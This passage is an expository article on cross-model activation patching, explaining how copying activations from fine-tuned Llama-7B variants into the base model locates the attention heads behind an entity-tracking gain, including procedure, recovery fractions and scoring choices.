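# Patching Fine-Tuned Activations into the Base Model to Locate Fine-Tuning Gains

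## Background: activations, circuits and the question of where a fine-tuning gain lies

Cross-model activation patching is a method for finding which part of a language model is responsible for an improvement from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower body of data. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-7B on a task that requires remembering which object is in which box. The model named the right object 66% of the time. A version fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although its extra training included nothing about boxes. The two networks have the same layout and differ only in their weights. Where in the network do the additional 16 points come from?

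Fine-tuning trains a *base model* further to produce a *fine-tuned model*. Before asking where a gain lies, we need a list of places where it could lie.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. At every position a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, maintains a vector of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-7B). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token alone, and each layer then adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block:

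$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(z'))$$

Here Norm only rescales the vector. The residual stream is a running sum, so an experimenter can replace one term and leave the others already in the sum unchanged. An *activation* is the vector that some part of the network computes at one position during one forward pass (one run from input to output).

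Attention heads move information between positions. From the stream $x_j$ at each position $j$, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at $i$ and all earlier positions, and turns the results into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. Then it mixes the values in those proportions and sends the mixture through an output projection $W_O$:

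$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head attends is separate from what it copies. The queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and the values and output projection determine what it copies from them. Fine-tuning could therefore improve a head by making it attend to the right box more reliably or by making it copy out a clearer representation of the information there.

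An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream.

Because later tokens never influence earlier ones, a model that is generating text can store the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed in a KV cache. An earlier token affects a later one only through these keys and values. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) uses the cache to separate two ways fine-tuning could act. If fine-tuning improved the processing of the sentence about the box, the improvement has to pass through the cache to reach the answer. If it improved only the computation at the position that produces the answer, the cache could stay unchanged.

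After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the current position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The *logit margin* between two candidate answers A and B is

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(A) - \mathrm{logit}(B) = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

so a margin of 2 makes A about 7.4 times as probable as B. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, who use the name "logit difference", trust this measure most when several measures disagree. Their reason is the running sum: each component adds its own amount to the stream, so (apart from the rescaling) it adds its own amount to the margin. Probabilities behave less well. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is coarser still, because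 it changes only when the right answer overtakes its rivals.

The margin can also mislead, because it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls as well as when the right answer's logit rises. An intervention that damages a confidently wrong model can therefore look like a repair. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Two models with a common origin

In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Training starts from the base model's weights $\Phi_0$ and ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where the update has as many numbers in it as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper alternative, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change:

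$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The rank, which is the inner dimension of that product, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of rank 8 and a width of 4,096. With these values, the update to a square matrix of 16.8 million entries has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. After training, adding $BA$ to $W_0$ gives an ordinary model with the base model's architecture, so for comparing components, a LoRA model has the same form as a fully fine-tuned one.

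It is less obvious that components can be compared across two models at all. Both models have a head 3 in layer 21, but the number is only a label. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that relabelling a network's intermediate neurons, and moving their weights with them, doesn't change its output. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Two networks trained from separate random starting points could therefore have the same skill without neuron 500 in one corresponding to neuron 500 in the other. Their units must be matched before the networks can be compared unit by unit. One method in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) pairs units whose activations are similar across the training data.

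There is good reason to expect each head and neuron in a fine-tuned model to correspond to the one with the same index in the base model, because the two models are identical when training starts. This is also true with LoRA, where $B$ starts at zero and so $BA$ is zero. Training then changes the weights, but nothing in it pushes two heads to swap roles. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) provides some evidence that the order is preserved. It applied a matching procedure to the neurons inside attention heads across different fine-tuning runs and found them already aligned. The check compared fine-tuned models with one another and not with the base model, though it would be odd for all of them to have reordered their neurons in the same way.

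Even with a shared numbering, the two models may encode information differently. The same work found that fine-tuning from one pretrained model can end in several distinct regions of weight space, with worse models between them. Prakash and colleagues also note that a fine-tuned model might encode information along different directions or at a different scale. The models' common origin makes it reasonable to try moving an activation from one to the other, but the experiment has to test whether the second model can use it.

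### Why scores and weight differences do not settle it

The two scores, 66% and 82%, measure the whole network, so they don't show whether a single head improved or every layer improved slightly.

Subtracting the weights looks more promising, since it yields a number for each component. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this for OLMo2-13B, an open language model, and found very small changes in the early layers and a steady climb after the midpoint. It concludes that fine-tuning stores the knowledge for a new task mainly in the late layers. But this takes the size of a change as a measure of its effect, and the two can come apart. For a small update, the effect on a score $F$ is roughly

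$$\Delta F \approx \sum_p \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

where $p$ runs over the individual weights $\theta_p$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use an approximation of this form to screen components quickly. Each weight's change counts in proportion to how sensitive the score is to that weight. A large change in weights to which the score is insensitive does nothing, and large changes that pull in opposite directions cancel.

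*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compared training selected subsets of weights with training random subsets. The random subsets changed by a similar amount, but the model's predictions hardly changed. The selected weights were mostly in the lower layers, while their effect on predictions, measured layer by layer, was largest in the later ones. So even when a weight change affects predictions, the effect may appear far from the changed weights.

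*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) provides the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of evidence. It compared two versions of a 64-layer code-writing model whose programs ran out of time at different rates. The weight differences were spread almost evenly over the network and were only slightly above average in layers 24 to 36. But swapping layers 16 to 47 from one version into the other reproduced the whole difference in behaviour, and layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, accounted for about half of it.

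Weight differences can suggest where to look for a fine-tuning gain. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found, across many fine-tuned models, that the amount of weight change a little past the middle of the network correlated well with the gain in accuracy, which is a good reason to look there first. But a correlation across many models can't show which heads made one particular model better at one particular task. Finding those heads requires changing part of the network and observing the effect on the output.

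### Circuits and ablation

Researchers who intervene on networks in this way often aim to find a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. The model's task was to continue sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". The circuit includes 26 of the heads, grouped into 7 classes by function.

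One way to test a proposed circuit is to disable everything outside it. *Mean ablation* disables a component by replacing its activation with the average over a dataset. This keeps what the component contributes on every input and removes what is specific to the current one. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero is an arbitrary value for a component that may never output anything near it. If the score does not drop when all heads outside the circuit are mean-ablated, the circuit can do the task without input-specific information from those heads.

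A circuit identifies the components that do the task, but not which of them account for the fine-tuning gain. A head can belong to the circuit in both models and work equally well in each. Ablation has the same limitation, since disabling a head in the fine-tuned model may ruin its answers even when the head does something the base model could already do perfectly well.

### Activation patching within one model

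Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced in another run. It ordinarily uses one model and two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Here the first is the *clean* input, with the answer "Rome", and the second is the *corrupted* input, with the answer "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on the clean input and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted input to measure the starting margin between "Rome" and "Paris". In a third run, again on the corrupted input, the experimenter overwrites one activation, such as the output of the MLP block in layer 10 at the last token, with the saved one. The model then recomputes everything downstream of that point as usual.

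If the output moves toward "Rome", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre. *Test, then Route* (2026) expresses the movement as a fraction, which in the present terms is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the margin in favour of "Rome" is +4 on the clean input and −4 on the corrupted one, and the patch brings it to +2. Then $R$ is 6/8, or 0.75. The same work also counts how often a patch flips the answer. It excludes from this count any patch that leaves the two candidate answers with a combined probability below 30%, so that a broken output is not mistaken for a changed answer.

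Repeating the patch for each layer and position gives a map of where the information is located. The map depends on the second prompt. Replacing the sentence about the Louvre with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would show which components detect the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would show which components determine the fact about the building that the model retrieves. A component that behaves identically in both runs never appears on the map, however much the model depends on it. Patching has an advantage over ablation because the experimenter can choose which difference to trace.

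### From two inputs to two models

A fine-tuning gain comes from what fine-tuning changed in the model, so Prakash and colleagues held the input fixed and varied the model. They gave the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompt, token for token, and copied the activation of a component in one model into the same component of the other. This comparison excludes abilities that the two models share to the same degree, much as ordinary patching excludes the English grammar common to both landmark prompts.

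Differences are harder to trace between two models than between two runs of the same model. In the landmark example, both runs use the same weights, so the difference enters at a known place, the name of the building, and spreads from there. With two models, it can enter at every layer that training altered. An activation saved from layer 20 of the fine-tuned model reflects that layer's new weights as well as all the changes in the layers below. In their LoRA experiments, Hu and colleagues trained only attention weights and froze the MLP blocks. Patching an MLP block's activations from such a model could still raise the base model's score, even though the block's weights are the same in both models.

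## How a cross-model patch is carried out and scored

A cross-model patch needs two models with the same architecture. The *source model* $M_S$ supplies an activation, and the experimenter writes it into a forward pass of the *receiving model* $M_R$. Let $a_c^S(x)$ be the activation that component $c$ computes when the source model processes input $x$. The patched run is

$$M_R^{\,c \leftarrow S}(x) = M_R\big(x \mid a_c := a_c^S(x)\big)$$

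The receiving model processes $x$ as usual until it reaches $c$, where the source model's value replaces its own. It then computes everything that depends on $c$ with its own weights. Earlier layers and other heads in the same layer keep their ordinary values. Prakash and colleagues introduced the method and abbreviate it as CMAP. In a *forward patch*, the fine-tuned model is the source and the base model is the receiver. A *reverse patch* swaps these roles.

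### The procedure

1. Align the tokens. Convert the prompt into tokens once and give both models the same sequence, so that each position holds the same token in both runs.
2. Run the source model and save the activations of the components under study.
3. Run both models without any patch and record their scores.
4. Run the receiving model again with a hook on component $c$. A hook is a function that the software calls when the forward pass reaches a chosen point. This one discards the value just computed and returns the saved one, and the pass continues from there.
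5. Score the output, then repeat over prompts and components.
6. Repeat step 4 with activations saved from the receiving model itself. The logits must equal those of its unpatched run.

Step 6 is the self-patch test, which is best run before trusting any result from step 5. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran the self-patches through the same code as the real ones and got exactly the unpatched logits in every retained record. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of what attention heads do, uses self-patches to interpret null results. If the self-patches have almost no effect, unstable patching can't explain why a real patch shows no effect.

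A hook that never fires also passes the test. A second check catches this failure by copying the whole residual stream after the last layer and applying the source model's final normalisation and output matrix to it. The result must match the source model's logits.

### Where to patch

The choice of site determines how much of the source model's computation enters the receiving run.

| Site | Taken from the source model | Left to the receiving model |
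|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer $\ell$, all positions | The combined result of everything up to layer $\ell$ | Layers $\ell+1$ onward |
| MLP output | One block's term in the running sum | The other terms and all later layers |
| Head output | One head's term in the running sum | The other terms and all later layers |
| Keys | What queries are compared with | The queries and the values |
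| Values | What a head mixes together | The attention weights |

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream before moving to finer sites. Patching the residual stream at all positions produces a *hybrid run*, with early layers from the source model and late layers from the other. As the patched layer $\ell$ approaches the last layer, the output must approach the source model's output on any task, so a high score there is expected. The depth at which the score climbs is more informative. Hybrid runs also raise the question of whether fine-tuning's changes to late layers depend on its changes to early ones, which needs a separate experiment.

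Patching only keys or only values separates where a head attends from what it copies. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does this within a single vision-language model. Its key patch recomputes one head's attention scores from the receiving run's query and the source run's keys. Its value patch keeps the receiving run's attention weights and changes only the values they mix. Between two models, a key patch relies on one model's queries still matching the other's keys, and fine-tuning may have changed that match.

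Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Overwriting a shared key changes every head in the group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each head's output vector, which is not shared.

An experimenter can also copy part of a vector. If $P$ projects onto a chosen set of directions, the receiving model's activation becomes

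$$a' = a^R + P\,(a^S - a^R)$$

When $P$ covers every direction, this is an ordinary patch. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows how much the choice of directions matters. Its base model scored 36.3%. Patching in the fine-tuned model's coordinates within a subspace called the Fourier plane raised the score to 37.3%, while patching along a few directions in which the two models' activations differ raised it to 73.0%. An experimenter who tried only the Fourier plane could have concluded that the layer did not contribute to the gain.

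### Before or after the output projection

"The output of a head" can mean either the mixture of values, $z$, or the vector $h = W_O z$ that the head adds to the residual stream after its output projection. Below, the superscripts $S$ and $R$ mark the source and receiving models.

If the experimenter copies $z$, the receiving model applies its own projection, and the stream receives $W_O^R z^S$. If the experimenter copies $h$, the stream receives $W_O^S z^S$, which includes the source model's projection. The full difference between the two models' heads splits accordingly:

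$$h^S - h^R = W_O^R\,(z^S - z^R) + (W_O^S - W_O^R)\,z^S$$

A patch before the projection supplies only the first term on the right, while a patch after it supplies both. If fine-tuning left $W_O$ frozen, as some LoRA set-ups do, the second term is zero and the two patches are equivalent. Otherwise an experimenter can run both, and any difference between their effects comes from the change in $W_O$.

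Patching before the projection is easier in practice, because most implementations multiply the outputs of all heads in a layer by one large $W_O$ and never compute $h$ for a single head. To copy $h$, the experimenter has to multiply $z^S$ by that head's slice of the source model's $W_O$.

MLP neurons raise the same issue. Sun and colleagues write a neuron's contribution to the stream as its activation times one row of a down-projection matrix, $a\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$, so copying $a$ still uses the receiving model's row. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, studied a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, a process that had changed the MLP down-projection. The experimenter divided each layer's 18,944 neurons into eight slices, then searched the slices and attention heads for a set whose replacement with base-model activations would undo the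 bad advice. The resulting set had 17 heads and no slices. This is only weak evidence that the MLP weights were unimportant, because neuron activations come before the down-projection, and replacing them would have left the altered matrix in place.

### One component or a set

Patching one component at a time ranks the components, but their scores don't sum to the effect of patching them together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared single-layer and joint patches within GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the peak effect of patching the whole window was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest that several layers may together perform a computation that none can do alone, and that a joint patch also stops the layers that a single-layer patch would leave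 unpatched from passing on the wrong information.

The effect of patching two components together can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. An activation saved from layer 20 of the fine-tuned model already includes the effect of an improved head in layer 12, so patching both may achieve little more than patching layer 20 alone.

Researchers therefore often rank components individually, patch the best ones together, and compare the result with random sets. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) does this within single models. It ranks heads on one group of examples and tests the top 8 or 16 on another, so that no head is selected because it happened to score well on the test examples. Random sets of the same size recovered between 0.02 and 0.08 of the effect on average. The LessWrong post builds its set greedily. It adds the best remaining unit, rescores the whole set, and keeps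 the unit only if the score improves and performance on unrelated science questions stays within a limit.

The number of runs soon becomes large. Llama-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each on 500 prompts takes 512,000 patched passes. Attribution patching replaces them with a linear estimate,

$$F\big(M_R^{\,c \leftarrow S}\big) - F(M_R) \approx \big(a_c^S - a_c^R\big) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_c}$$

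where $F$ is the score. One backward pass through the receiving model gives the gradient for every component at once. Sun and colleagues measured what their similar shortcut for weight changes costs. On a model with 3 billion parameters it cut the time for ranking heads from 385 seconds to 4, but only about two-thirds of the top 20 heads matched the exact ranking. That is good enough for choosing candidates to patch properly.

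### Which positions, and how many tokens

In the box task, the experimenter can patch a component at the last position (where the model produces the answer), at the positions of the description, or at every position. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible* separates these cases within one model by setting a group of heads to zero at every position, then restoring their activations at the prompt positions and at the answer positions in turn. Restoring the prompt positions shows which heads contribute before the answer begins.

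The separation is less clean between two models. A head in the fine-tuned model computes its activation at the last position by attending to earlier tokens, which the fine-tuned model has also processed. Patching only the last position can therefore carry over an improvement that arose while the model was processing the description. Copying only the KV cache, as Loos and Eberle do, isolates the effect of the earlier tokens better.

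If the score depends on one predicted token, the experimenter can run the source model first, save its activations, and unload it. A long answer is harder to patch because each token the patched model generates becomes part of the input, and the source model must process it before supplying the next activation. Both models therefore have to stay in memory. For two models of 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 28 GB. The source model is also continuing a text that it might never have written. Patching only while the models process the prompt takes less computation and memory, but the effect may fade as the answer gets longer.

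As a compromise for short continuations, Zhou fixes one that begins with the fine-tuned model's preferred token and another that begins with the base model's, then feeds both through the hybrid runs. The score is the log probability of the first text minus that of the second. Every run scores the same words, so the text can't diverge between runs, but the score doesn't show what a hybrid would write if it generated freely.

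### The recovery fraction

A raw score after patching means little without the two unpatched scores beside it. The *recovery fraction* of a forward patch has the same form as the fraction $R$ for two inputs, with the scores of the two models in place of the clean and corrupted margins:

$$\rho = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{fine-tuned}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

Take the accuracies of 0.66 and 0.82 from the box task, and suppose that patching one group of heads brings the base model to 0.78. Then

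$$\rho = \frac{0.78 - 0.66}{0.82 - 0.66} = \frac{0.12}{0.16} = 0.75$$

and the patch recovers three-quarters of the gain. A value of 0 means no net change, a negative value means that the patch made the base model worse, and a value above 1 means that the patched model beat the fine-tuned one.

Subtracting the base score in the denominator is essential because dividing the patched score by the fine-tuned score alone would give the unpatched base model 0.66/0.82, or 80%, even though it recovers none of the fine-tuning gain.

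With 500 prompts, the example corresponds to 330 right answers for the base model, 410 for the fine-tuned model and 390 for the patched model. The patch has a net gain of 60 right answers, compared with 80 from fine-tuning, but the prompts it corrects may not be ones the fine-tuned model gets right. It might, for example, have corrected 75 answers and spoiled 15. Counting how many of the fine-tuned model's corrections the patch reproduces would show how much the two overlap, and it needs no extra runs.

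When the gap is close to zero, the recovery fraction $\rho$ becomes meaningless. In Prakash and colleagues' test, Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on user conversations, scored 0.67 against the base model's 0.66, a difference of about five answers on 500 prompts. A patch that happened to correct three more answers would be scored as recovering 60% of a gain that may not exist. Even with a gap of 0.16, sampling error in the patched accuracy alone makes $\rho$ uncertain by roughly 0.12, if we treat the prompts as independent draws and the other two scores as fixed.

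The same problem can arise on individual prompts when the score is continuous. Sun and colleagues divide by each input's own gap and then average the ratios. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning within single models, averages its reference scores over the dataset before dividing. If one prompt has a gap of 4 logits and another has a gap of 0.1, and a patch adds 2 and 0.3 respectively, the separate ratios are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 2.3/4.1, or 0.56. The second figure is more believable because the prompt with hardly any gap no longer dominates. A researcher who prefers separate ratios should at least exclude prompts with tiny gaps, and fix the cutoff before looking at the results.

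### Choosing the score

Accuracy measures what people usually want from fine-tuning, but it misses partial progress. Suppose the right answer trails a wrong one by 1 logit in the base model, and three heads from the fine-tuned model would each improve that margin by 0.6. No single head corrects the answer, so each scores zero on accuracy, even though any two together would correct it. Measured by logit margin, each scores 0.6. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers to measure a patch's success by the fractional change in the margin rather than by a count of flipped answers.

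A margin requires two candidate tokens, and many tasks have no obvious pair. Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt, each choosing its most likely token at every step, until their tokens first differ. Those two tokens become the pair. This method doesn't require an answer key, but the margin then measures resemblance to the fine-tuned model rather than correctness.

Measuring plain probability can miss components that lower the score. Zhang and Nanda give the example of an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses the right name. The right name already had a probability of only 0.03 in the run they patched, so the head could barely lower it further and a probability-based test missed it. Likewise, if a base model gives the right answer little probability, such a test would miss any component that fine-tuning made worse. The margin avoids this problem because it has no lower limit.

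KL divergence compares the whole output distribution instead of two tokens. If $P_F$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution over the vocabulary and $Q$ is another one,

$$D(P_F \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P_F(t) \log \frac{P_F(t)}{Q(t)}$$

and the corresponding recovery is $1 - D(P_F \| P_{\text{patched}})/D(P_F \| P_{\text{base}})$. It rewards any movement toward the fine-tuned model, including changes of tone or formatting that have nothing to do with the task. For finding a gain in one specific skill this is a serious drawback. For asking how far a patch reproduces the fine-tuned model as a whole, it is a natural measure.

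Sun and colleagues studied instructions such as answering entirely in capitals, which a model must follow across a whole response, so one token is a poor test of success. At one chosen layer, they computed the average difference between the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the instruction and without it. This difference is a direction, and they scored each run by how closely its own residual stream at that layer points in it. To check that the direction mattered, they added it to the base model's residual stream, and the base model followed the instructions more often. The method worked for six tasks from an instruction-following benchmark, but on the others the direction was too weak to use. The score also can't measure the effect of components in layers after the chosen one, so they used KL divergence for those.

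A score used in place of written answers may rank interventions wrongly. In the LessWrong post, the margin between safe and unsafe multiple-choice answers was slightly higher when the model that gives bad advice was prompted to be careful (+12.7) than when it was shown three examples of safe answers (+11.7). But another language model, which judged the written answers and was not told their origin, rated 10 of 36 safe with the careful prompt and 23 with the examples. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible* similarly treats a change in log probabilities that leaves the order of the answers unchanged as evidence that a patch had an effect, but not that it transferred a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for the search and find accuracy suitable for confirming a result. For behaviour that only appears in longer text, the confirmation has to include generated answers.

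### Chat templates, vocabularies and caches

A chat model usually receives its input inside a template with special tokens that mark who is speaking, and a base model usually doesn't. If each model gets its usual format, the positions no longer line up and step 1 fails. If both get the template, the base model may have had little or no training on the special tokens. Zhou gave both models the raw prompt, which guarantees identical tokens and positions but isn't the chat model's normal input. Part of the measured gap might then come from the format, so he also measured his main effect after text that each model had generated in its own way. The effect remained positive and similar in size.

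Fine-tuning sometimes adds tokens to the vocabulary, so one model may produce scores for tokens the other lacks. Zhou excluded cases where the tokenizers disagreed and masked invalid vocabulary entries. KL divergence likewise makes sense only over tokens both models share.

Fine-tuning may also have changed the output matrix. If so, part of the gain comes from outside the attention heads and MLP blocks, and patching those components leaves the base model's output matrix in place. Zhou controls for this by applying one model's final normalisation and output matrix to every run. Switching from the fine-tuned model's versions to the base model's changed his average effect across five model pairs only slightly, from 1.680 to 1.704 logits.

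The KV cache can cause an error that is not apparent from the output. Suppose the experimenter patches layer 10 at every position, but the run takes the later layers' keys and values for earlier tokens from a cache filled before the patch. At the last position, layers 11 and above then attend to unpatched versions of those tokens, and most of the patch does not affect the answer. The self-patch test can't detect this, because in a self-patch the old and new values are identical. Zhou discards the cache and recomputes the full sequence for every hybrid run. Caching is safe during generation if each model keeps its own cache and the patch is active from the first token. Comparing the logits with those of an uncached run on a few prompts will confirm this.

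## The entity-tracking experiment on Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

Prakash and colleagues did most of the work in their 2024 study before copying any activations between models. They first identified the attention heads that do the box task in Llama-7B, then worked out what kind of information each group of heads carries, and checked that the same heads do the same job after fine-tuning. Finally, they copied the activations of groups of heads from the fine-tuned models into the base model.

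### The task and the models

The task is a simplified version of a test that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published in 2023. Each prompt describes seven boxes with one object in each, then asks about one of them:

> The lamp is in Box R, the coin is in Box C, the drum is in Box V, the rope is in Box F, the book is in Box P, the hat is in Box L, the key is in Box T. Box V contains the

The correct next word is "drum". The labels are random letters, every object is a single token, and no object moves after the description. A model that picks one of the seven objects at random scores 0.14. In Kim and Schuster's version, the description uses the same wording as the question ("Box V contains the drum"), so a model could answer by finding the earlier copy of "Box V contains the" and repeating the next word. Prakash and colleagues put the object before the label to rule out this shortcut.

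Besides Llama-7B and Vicuna-7B, the experiment included two models trained on the same synthetic arithmetic problems, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning. Comparing these two can show whether a result depends on LoRA. Goat and FLoat both scored 0.82, compared with 0.66 for Llama-7B. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two of these scores is about 3 percentage points, so the 16-point gain is far too large to be sampling noise.

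### Finding the circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues used *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching within one model, to find the heads involved. Path patching replaces a head's output only for one chosen receiver, such as the final logits or the queries of a particular later head, whereas an ordinary patch replaces it for everything downstream. This shows whether the patched head influences that receiver directly.

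For each of 300 prompts, they wrote a noise prompt with a random question, random labels and random objects. They then ran the original prompt while feeding the receiver the sending head's activation from the noise prompt. If $p_{\text{org}}$ is the probability of the right answer before this change and $p_{\text{patch}}$ the probability after it, the score of the path is

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

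A path that lowers the right answer from 0.60 to 0.45 scores −0.25. The search keeps the paths with the most negative scores and works backwards from the output. It starts with the heads that affect the logits directly, then looks for the heads that affect those heads, and so on. This produced four groups. In the order in which information flows through them, and using the names that the study later gave them, they are:

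| Group | Token position | What the heads do | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | The label in the description ("V") | Collect information from their own clause | 5 |
| Position Detector | The label in the question ("V") | Copy information from the earlier mention of the label | 20 |
| Position Transmitter | The last token ("the") | Copy it from the question's label to the last token | 7 |
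| Value Fetcher | The last token ("the") | Use it to attend to the right object ("drum") and copy that object | 40 |

The Position Transmitters affect the queries of the Value Fetchers, so they influence where the Value Fetchers attend. The other links run through values, so they influence what the next group copies. The model takes the answer directly from the token "drum", rather than first moving the object to its box label and reading it from there.

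A separate test supports this route. Prakash and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to one earlier position in every layer, then unblocked the layers one at a time. Accuracy depended on the last token being able to attend to the label in the question in the early layers and to the right object in the later layers. Blocking a random position instead did not reduce accuracy.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues began with 90 and removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance when other heads in the same group were disabled, which left 72. Each entry is a head at one token position, so the same head can appear more than once, as head 23 of layer 11 does in three groups. The published lists contain 67 distinct heads out of Llama-7B's 1,024. The conference slides give the total number of candidates as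 55,296, or 1,024 heads at each of 54 positions.

Llama-7B still scored 0.66, the same as the full model, when every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position averaged 0.00. The circuit's 72 heads are therefore enough to match the full model's score, as long as all the MLP blocks are left intact. The search covered only attention heads because the study focused mainly on how information moves between tokens.

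Some heads outside the circuit must contribute. When Prakash and colleagues knocked out all 40 Value Fetchers, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0.00, but the full model still scored 0.19. Without the Position Transmitters, the circuit scored 0.02 and the full model 0.23. A few of the outside heads may be backups that become active only when the usual ones fail. Removing the Structure Readers did little damage to the full model, which still scored 0.58. One reason may be that the earliest Structure Reader is in layer 8, and 8 of the 20 Position Detectors are in that layer or an earlier one, so they can't receive anything from the Structure Readers.

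### Assigning the roles

Path patching shows which heads are connected, but not what information passes between them, which could be the object's name, the letter on the box or the box's place in the list. To distinguish these, Prakash and colleagues used *desiderata-based component masking* (DCM). A desideratum is a pair of prompts and the answer the model should give if the patched heads carry one particular kind of information.

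Take as the original prompt a short description in which the hat is in Box P, the coin is in Box Q and the drum is in Box R, followed by a question about Box P. The alternate prompt puts a nail in Box A, a spoon in Box B and a bell in Box C. The experimenter patches heads from the alternate run into the original one:

| Information tested | Question in the alternate prompt | Answer if the heads carry that information |
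|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B | "spoon", the object in the alternate prompt |
| Label | Box Q | "coin", the object in Box Q of the original |
| Position | Box C | "drum", the third object of the original |

For each group and each desideratum, DCM learns by gradient descent which heads to patch. Every head $h$ has a mask value $w_h$, which is 1 if the head keeps its own activation and 0 if the alternate one replaces it. Training on 1,000 prompt pairs minimises

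$$\mathcal{L} = -\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + 0.01 \sum_h (1 - w_h)$$

The first term rewards the target answer and the second penalises every head the mask patches, so a head stays in the set only if it helps produce that answer. Since the method optimises all the heads in a group together, it can find heads that produce the target answer only in combination.

All 40 Value Fetchers carried information about the object. Five of the 7 Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried position information. The Structure Readers showed no effect in any of the three tests, so they are named only for where they attend, which is mostly within their own clause.

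Prakash and colleagues then patched the same sets of heads within each fine-tuned model, with the same kinds of prompt pairs. Each group had the same role as in Llama-7B. The position heads worked about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in the base model, and better in FLoat. The Value Fetchers improved in all three, by 20% in Goat. Even without patching between models, these results suggested that the Value Fetchers were a likely source of the gain.

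### The circuit after fine-tuning

Next, Prakash and colleagues took the 72 heads found in Llama-7B and tested them in the fine-tuned models without changing the list. They define the circuit's *faithfulness* as its accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Full model | Llama circuit only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
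| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

They conclude that primarily the same circuit performs the task in all four models. But for the two arithmetic models, faithfulness overstates how much of the gain the circuit explains, because most of the accuracy it counts was there before fine-tuning. In Goat, the circuit scores 7 points above the base model, which is 44% of the 16-point gain from fine-tuning. In FLoat, it scores 6 points above, or 38% of a 16-point gain. Mean-ablating the heads outside the original circuit therefore removes more than half of the gain in both models.

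They therefore repeated the whole search in Goat and in FLoat. Each search gave a circuit of 175 heads, which scored 0.81 in Goat and 0.82 in FLoat, practically the full accuracy of each model. The new circuits have the same four groups at the same token positions:

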